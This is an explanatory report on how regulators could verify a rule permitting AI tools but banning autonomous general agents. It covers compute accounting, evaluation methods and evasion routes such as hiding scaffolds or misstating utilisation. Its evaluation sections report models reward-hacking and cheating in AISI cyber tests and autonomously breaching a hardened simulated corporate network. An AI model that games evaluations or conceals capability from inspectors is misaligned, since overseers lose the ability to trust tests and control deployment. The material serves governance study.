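# Verifying that AI developers build only tools and not autonomous general agents

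## What would a tool-only rule forbid?

A tool-only rule is a law or international agreement that permits AI tools but forbids AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. Supporters want AI that helps doctors, programmers and scientists, but not AI that could, without supervision, do their whole jobs or run a company. Verification means gathering evidence that a developer obeys the rule. This evidence might come from model tests, training records, signals from computer chips, usage logs, visits to the developer's premises, or intelligence about undisclosed projects.

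No tool-only rule is in force anywhere. The advanced AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, two members of the US Congress unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described calls from industry and government for a pause at the time, and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in that Congress. Almost everything known about verifying a tool-only rule therefore comes from methods built for related purposes, such as safety testing, export control and the monitoring of arms treaties.

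### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure. The work has several stages, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they often overlap in practice.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, from which a language model learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language, fact and computer code, but it tends to continue the text when a user wants an answer.

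Mid-training follows in many recent models. Developers use it to lengthen the text that a model can take in at once and to add material they want it trained on before the final stages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that mid-training extended the Ling models' limit to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), and that including worked reasoning raised the performance that later training could reach. Budgets for lengthening the context alone range from 20 billion to 800 billion tokens, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives 250 billion for one model.

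Some developers also include agent traces in this stage. A trace records a model's actions and what the environment returned after each one, such as the contents of a file, a test log, or an error message. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent work also trains models to predict the environment's responses, so that they learn how it reacts to what they do. A base model can therefore learn from examples of agent behavior before it is rewarded for acting as an agent.

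Fine-tuning narrows the model to a role. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good responses written by people or by a stronger model. Developers use this method to turn a base model into an assistant, or to make a general model better at reading X-rays.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward instead of by imitation. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, called a rollout, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, a rollout may be one long answer. In agentic reinforcement learning, a rollout covers many steps in an environment, for example a software project with a command line, and the reward depends on the outcome, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests.

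Inference means running the finished model. The weights no longer change, but the model can use more or less computation on a question, and a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and extra computation during inference, and less from model size alone.

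On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. A scaffold is the software around it that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, perhaps to open a file, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold stops it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reduces the loop to two lines of code, `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. People decide which tools are available, and the model's output determines which of them are used, when and how.

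### One model in three settings

Suppose a programmer uses a general model to fix a faulty program in one of three ways. In the first, the programmer pastes in the faulty code and asks what is wrong, the model explains, and the programmer makes the repair. In the second, the model runs inside an editor. The programmer asks it to fix one file, and it proposes a change that takes effect when the programmer accepts it. In the third, the programmer tells the model to get the whole project working by morning and goes to bed. The model reads and changes files, runs the tests, and tries another approach when one fails, taking perhaps several hundred steps in all.

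The model works as a tool in the first two settings, because a person uses or approves its output before it has any effect. In the third it is part of an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. All three settings use the same weights and differ only in the scaffold, the permissions and whether the programmer is there to supervise.

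*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point by describing a single request at five levels of autonomy, with the capability of the underlying model held constant. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Usage data support this, at least for coding. Early in 2026, Anthropic analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the whole explanation and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

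Agency therefore covers both how far a system can work as an agent and how far it does, which can differ, and researchers have no settled scale for either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, includes only systems that meet four criteria of agency, one of which is the ability to break a broad objective such as "make money" into subgoals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also uses four properties (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and finds no standard way of measuring degrees of autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations presented as measures of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. This is awkward for a regulator, because a benchmark score shows how well a system performs but not how much its users let it work unsupervised.

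### Aguirre's criterion

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published in March 2025, gives the fullest statement of the idea of drawing the line at a combination of properties. It proposes sorting AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and not building those that are high in all three, which it calls keeping the Gates closed. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, but the essay states personal views.

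An appendix defines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform," many-step tasks or complex actions of real-world relevance without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

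Aguirre singles out the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence because, he argues, only humans now have it, and it would let machines replace people wholesale. A system that lacks one of these properties is more limited. A self-driving car only drives, a general assistant of modest ability can do only modest harm, and a brilliant general system that merely answers questions leaves the acting to someone else. He says systems with two of the properties still need major efforts to manage, and an expert system for virology might deserve stricter treatment even if it were narrow and passive.

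A tool-only rule would still allow many systems. Aguirre lists capable question-answering systems, narrow systems with superhuman skill, general systems at roughly human level, and human-monitored combinations of several AI components and ordinary software. Some agents would stay legal too, as long as they are narrow or weak. "Tool" in "tool-only" therefore covers more than the programmer's first two settings.

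The essay's proposed regulations are also less strict than its talk of closed Gates suggests. They have five tiers. Several tiers require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier in Aguirre's scheme | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
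| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with a non-removable off-switch and other specifications |
| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

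Only the last tier is an outright ban, which would stand until an international agreement lifted it. It depends on an amount of computing, which the essay counts under a separate scheme. A system strong in all three properties needs advance permission and a guarantee. According to the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, such systems must not be built "until we can guarantee they are secure." Aguirre holds that nobody can control such a system at the superhuman end, so the permission requirement may amount to a ban there for the foreseeable future. But a strict tool-only rule would be stricter than the tiers as written, because it would offer no licence.

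The words "can easily be made to perform" matter most for verification, because they extend the criterion from what a system does to what it could be made to do. The essay repeats the idea in its exemption from strict liability for "passive" AI, which must be very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Without such wording, a developer could evade the rule by removing the scaffold from an agent before an inspection and restoring it afterwards. The wording also means that a model that has only ever answered questions may count as autonomous, because someone could write a scaffold for it in an afternoon.

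Better models are easier to turn into agents. Aguirre points out that each step of a 20-step task must be about 97 per cent reliable for the whole task to succeed half the time. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all 20 succeed with probability *p*²⁰. At 90 per cent reliability per step, the whole task succeeds about one time in eight; at 99 per cent, four times in five; at 99.9 per cent, 98 times in a hundred. A scaffold that produces a hopeless agent with a weak model therefore produces a useful one with a strong model.

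This probably explains why the essay gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without autonomy, even though it says elsewhere that wrappers can turn language models into agents. It also means that the three properties are not independent. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with limited planning ability, or question-answering systems that avoid requests for action. If neither works, there could be almost no systems that are capable, general and passive, and a rule meant to forbid agents would in effect forbid capable general models.

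### What the rule could attach to

A legislator who accepts the criterion still has to decide whether the law should regulate how a developer trains a model, what the finished model can do, how people deploy it, or what the developer intends.

A rule about training might forbid agentic reinforcement learning for general models. The nearest existing proposals limit the scale of training instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, track AI chips to check the caps, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. They add that the political will for it does not yet exist. The evidence for enforcing a training rule would be the code, data, logs and records of chip activity that training leaves behind.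 Permitted training might still produce the kind of system the rule is meant to prevent.

Rules about capability regulate the product directly. The bill mentioned above, summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or better performance across a broad range of tasks. That part of the definition does not require autonomy, so the ban is stricter than a tool-only rule and would cover such a system even if it only answered questions and never acted on its own.

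The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closer to Aguirre's combination. It defines superintelligence as AI that combines, or can easily be modified to combine, long autonomous operation, human-level breadth and a potential capacity to modify itself. The bill would set up a testing programme and bar developers who don't take part from deploying advanced systems, but it would not ban superintelligence itself. Applying either definition requires tests of the model by someone free to modify it, and neither sets a limit on how much effort still counts as "easily".

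Deployment rules regulate what people let a model do, regardless of what it could do. A modest example is California's "No Robo Bosses Act", an employment law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and that a human must corroborate the system's output if employers rely primarily on it. The governor has since signed it, as Hale (2026) reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. To check compliance with a rule of this kind, an inspector needs usage logs, records of permissions, and some evidence that people reviewed the output before approving it. The developer still holds the model, so it can also stop complying overnight.

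Intent is the hardest to observe. A law could forbid developing general AI to operate autonomously, much as the Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes but forbids it for weapons. The evidence would then be plans, budgets, job advertisements, internal messages and staff testimony. Other rules can also depend on intent. Aguirre, for example, counts a system as narrow partly by what its makers specifically designed and trained it to do.

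Which developers break a tool-only rule depends on whether it covers training, capability, deployment or intent. Suppose a developer trains a general model with agentic reinforcement learning on programming tasks because this improves its answers, then sells it only as a chat assistant. This would break a rule about training and very likely one about capability, but would not break a rule about deployment or intent. If another developer does no agentic training but puts its model in a scaffold and lets it run the company's research at night, it complies with the training rule and breaks the deployment rule.

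### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors of nuclear material distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, and the same distinction applies to AI developers. Correctness means that what the developer declared is true, for example that the declared model is the one on the servers, the training run used the listed data, and the logs are genuine. Completeness means that the developer left nothing out, such as a second training run, a copy of the weights on rented machines, or a scaffold that only the research staff can open. Inspectors can establish correctness by examining what was declared, but they can't establish completeness by inspecting declared models and sites alone, because the developer may have left something out of the declaration.

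Inspectors can also miss a developer that is running forbidden agents or accuse one whose product is lawful. Because agency is a matter of degree, any cutoff will produce some errors of both kinds. Suppose a rule allowed general models of expert ability to take at most ten actions without human approval. A coding assistant that opened eleven files to answer one question would set off an alarm, while an agent that paused after every ninth action for an employee who always pressed "yes" would pass.

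## Why is agency harder to verify than computing power?

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, is one of the few properties of AI development that an outsider can put a number on. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) published a formula that multiplies the number of chips (*N*), the seconds they run (*L*), their peak speed (*H*) and the average share of that speed they achieve, called utilisation (*U*):

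*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the training run uses 10⁴ × 2.592 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector who knows the size of the cluster, the type of chip and the dates needs only the utilisation to calculate the total computing power used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that utilisation is between 20 and 60 per cent in practice. The formula multiplies these quantities, so any percentage error in utilisation produces the same percentage error in the total. In the example, the total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20 per cent and 1.56 × 10²⁵ at 60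 per cent. This matters most close to a legal limit. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer in the example could report a total just below that limit by giving utilisation as 38 per cent instead of 40. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent in such estimates.

The inspector can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a typical language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of training tokens. Running each token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with the chip records above. Erben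 and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. A developer that wants to understate its training compute therefore has to falsify two sets of records so that they still agree.

### What to count

Some of this precision rests on convention. Aguirre proposes to start from an output of a model and work backwards through what he calls the compute causal graph. The graph contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, and it stops where a person made a significant change to the input. From it he derives three quantities:

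- Training Compute is everything that went into the network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is everything that went into one particular output, including the training of all the networks involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the compute spent on the next output divided by the time between outputs. For one network running steadily, it is about the speed of the cluster.

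Under his plan, developers would register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second (about a thousand H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a process called distillation, Aguirre includes the large model's training in the small model's total compute and the Commission does not. If the large model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the small one took 10²³, Aguirre's figure could be about a hundred times the Commission's. Regulators can settle this by choosing a definition, and inspectors working from the same records should then get roughly the same answer.

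The compute total does not show what the developer made. A developer could have used the 10,000 chips that month to train a translator on pairs of sentences in two hundred languages, or to train an agent on web pages and code, followed by agentic reinforcement learning. In either case, the developer would truthfully declare 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's worked examples include an image generator at about 10²³ FLOP and a language model at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

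### Why agency resists the same treatment

Arms control agreements have often set limits in measurable units. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Agency has no comparable unit. A regulator could invent one, such as the number of actions between human approvals or the length of the tasks a system completes, but these measures would rank systems differently. A trading bot takes thousands of unapproved actions a day, all of the same kind, while a research agent might take forty, any of which could redirect a project.

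The EU faced this difficulty in defining generality, another of Aguirre's three properties. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that the Commission did not think it feasible to specify this precisely, given the variety of capabilities and uses. The Commission's working criterion relies partly on a compute threshold.

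Agency comes in degrees, which makes it hard to verify mainly because it has no unit of measurement, so two inspectors can't tell whether they are applying the same limit. Compute and the speed of a car also come in degrees, but they have units, and legislators set somewhat arbitrary limits on both.

Agency also depends on the scaffold and the permissions, which an inspector will not see by examining only the weights. Under wording like Aguirre's "can easily be made to perform", the inspector no longer needs to find the actual scaffold but has to consider every scaffold that someone could easily write.

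A model can also become agentic after an inspection, through a new scaffold or a little more training, whereas the compute already used to train it is fixed and further training only adds to the total. Compute rules tend not to cover such small additions. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. In the example above, that is ten days on the whole cluster. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning, according to Erben and colleagues. That equals a quarter of the compute used before post-training, so an outside company that did the same to someone else's model would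 have stayed below the one-third threshold.

Inspectors could see later changes to a model if they had continued access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors would have to stay indefinitely, and nothing comparable is possible once a developer has published the weights.

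The most serious difficulty is that showing a model cannot act as an agent is logically harder than showing that it can. One working combination of prompt, scaffold and fine-tuning is enough to show that it can, but a tester who wants to show the opposite has to rule out every combination within the effort that the law counts as easy. Failed attempts are evidence, and its strength can be measured statistically, but someone more skilled might still have succeeded. Erben and colleagues make the same point about capability tests in general, noting that a model may fail a task because the tester did not draw the ability out.

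Verifying compute rules also means verifying a negative claim, that the developer did no undeclared training. But chips can be counted, and each has only so many hours in a month. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The 10,000 chips in the example have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 694,000 of them, so inspectors who have verified more than about 90 per cent of the hours can rule it out for that month. They would need to verify more to rule out a run with higher utilisation or one spread over several months. Scher and Thiergart expect the verification itself to be difficult, but the inspectors know how many hours are left to check,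 whereas a tester who has tried 500 scaffolds doesn't know how many are left to try.

### Verifying a proxy instead

Governments can still choose to verify something easier to check that usually accompanies what they fear. The most developed example is the draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

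The draft does not define agency. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. Instead of requiring a test, the draft legally presumes intent. Unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors never have to establish what a developer intended or what its model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these before training, and that compute is "an available proxy".

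| Limit in the draft | Consequence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | Prohibited above this | Slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴; leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| 10²³ FLOP in further training of models that predate the agreement | Prohibited above this | Governments can't stop people using weights that are already public, but can prevent large modifications |
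| 10²² FLOP in a training run | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only | Hobbyists would not cross it by accident; models at this scale have so far seemed innocuous |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent, in one cluster | Declared site with monitoring | Cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own as many; 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |

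Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, so limits on compute would not be enough. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved techniques, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

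The research limits are vaguer than the compute limits. An international body would have to decide what counts as a "significant" gain in capability and whether each project is a specific application or advances general ability, and it could not settle either question by calculation.

### What the proxy misses and what it wrongly catches

A tool-only rule based on these limits would miss agents that need no new training. The draft lets people keep running existing models, and its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. The definition seems to exclude most scaffolds too, although the notes on research would cover inference algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They considered this tolerable because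 models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, but they warn that monitoring could become impossible as capabilities grow. Under a tool-only rule, existing models would need monitoring from the start, because one running unsupervised may already be a forbidden agent.

It would also miss small amounts of training. By the draft's own figures, 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week without being declared or inspected. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so this is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens of agent traces, which is more than some developers use in mid-training to lengthen a model's context.

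The limits would also catch harmless tools. A translator or medical model that needs more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be as illegal as an agent of the same size unless it got an exemption. The draft names self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates for exemption. But to grant one, officials would have to judge what a system is and what it could become, and computing power was used as a proxy to avoid that judgement.

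How much these errors matter depends on the aim. MIRI's researchers want to halt the advance of general AI altogether, so forbidding a translator is a small loss to them. Supporters of a tool-only rule want capable tools, and a compute limit low enough to exclude capable agents would also exclude most of those tools. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and doubts that a cap would prevent dangerous general AI unless it were quite low. Among his exemptions from strict liability, though, low compute is easier to prove than passivity. A developer need only supply credible estimates to claim low compute, but needs a safety case approved by an agency or accredited auditor to claim that its AI is "passive".

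### Falling compute needs

Any fixed limit also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year. If that continues, a capability that now needs 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the 10²⁴ ban threshold in a little over two years, and below the 10²² reporting threshold in a little over six. Aguirre cites a slower fall, by a factor of 2.5 a year, for image recognition. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the requirement about sevenfold.

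The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop training from getting cheaper. A tool-only rule would presumably encourage research on better tools, and much of what makes a general tool cheaper to train also makes an agent cheaper to train.

Regulators could lower the compute limit each year, as Aguirre suggests an international agency might. If they divided it by three each year, the limit after four years would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in nine days. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. The ban would also cover all eight of the small models in the European Commission's worked examples, including an image generator. For reasons like these, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given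 time, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability. A tool-only rule would need thresholds that track a fixed level of capability, because a system that counts as a forbidden agent today will still be one when training it takes a hundredth as much compute.

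## Can tests show that a finished model cannot act as an agent?

The leading general models now easily pass tests of whether they can act as agents. Under wording like Aguirre's, a developer would have to show that its model cannot act as an agent, and the evidence would come from capability evaluations. In these evaluations, testers give a model a task, a scaffold and a sandbox (a computer environment closed off from the outside world), let it work alone, and check what it achieved.

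### How testers measure agentic capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for autonomous capabilities, developed the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time.

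To find this length, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. One way to write the curve is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

*P* is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

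METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets the score without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already noted in January that it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

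No developer could plausibly claim that such a model is unable to act as an agent, at least in software work. Tests of inability therefore matter mainly for weaker models, and for any general model that a developer has deliberately made passive, as Aguirre suggests. Even for these models, a short time horizon on software tasks would not prove inability. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and its tasks have clearer goals than most jobs do.

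Other tests put the agent in an unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation, comes without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. An attack takes many steps, and later steps depend on what the agent found earlier.

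### What 300 failures prove

Success on a test proves that a model has a capability only if the model did not cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read the record of a run before counting it as a success.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, lost track of its earlier work because the scaffold discarded it, or refused the task because of its safety training. Evaluators try to remove these other causes through better prompts and scaffolds or further training, which is called elicitation.

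Statistics can deal with one of them, bad luck. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is *p* and the testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that every trial fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. An agent with a higher success rate than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of failing all 300 times.

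A success rate of 1 per cent is still enough for someone who can keep trying. A hundred independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and an attacker needs only one for a task like breaking into a network. Testers need 3,000 failures to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. On the hardest AISI network, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 3,000 about $500,000.

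The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose testers reach 300 trials by running 50 tasks six times each. If an agent that fails a task once always fails it, the five repeats of each task add no information, and the bound is 3/50, or 6 per cent.

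Even if the trials are fully independent, the 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of task and the scaffold that the testers used. Running more trials with a poor scaffold makes the estimate for that scaffold more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would perform with a better one.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1 per cent. An inspector could have taken this as good evidence that those models could not find their way around an unfamiliar environment.

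In July, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol model was scoring so badly on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the official scaffold did not retain the model's reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI set the scaffold to retain it and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Scores tripled with no change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

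GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, did far better on both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, compares the two setups at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

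| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used the standard setup at medium effort would have seen the model fail most of a benchmark that it could solve almost completely. The test would also have cost more, about $48,000 compared with $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model needed more actions when it reasoned less.

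*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one in November. Much of the rise since March came from better models, since the standard score went from under 1 per cent to 70. But the scaffold alone still added about 30 points.

OpenAI looked for the missing points because it wanted a higher score. Under a tool-only rule, a developer would want its model to fail and would have little reason to tell an inspector which two settings to change. Outsiders might find them anyway. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Once a good scaffold is public, using it takes much less effort than inventing it, so a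 model can become "easily" convertible into an agent without any change to its weights.

### Zero Energy: a network that stopped one generation

AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly new models can make a negative result out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

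AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the agent to find.

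Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches for attacks. The agent starts on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login. Its goal is to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents received only this objective.

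GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and about 73 million tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that no human helped. The agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

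If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs put the 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate at about 78 per cent. Twelve failures would have been only weak evidence of inability, because they would have left an upper bound of about 22 per cent. A negative result can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI was still writing about GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle scores at the end of July, and ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's five weeks later, so an inspector who had cleared the older model would have had to test the new one.

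The setup mattered here too, making the test easier in some ways and harder in others. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. With them on, a refusal could have been mistaken for inability. A mistake in the router's configuration made the range easier than AISI intended, because it let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. On the other hand, AISI said that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

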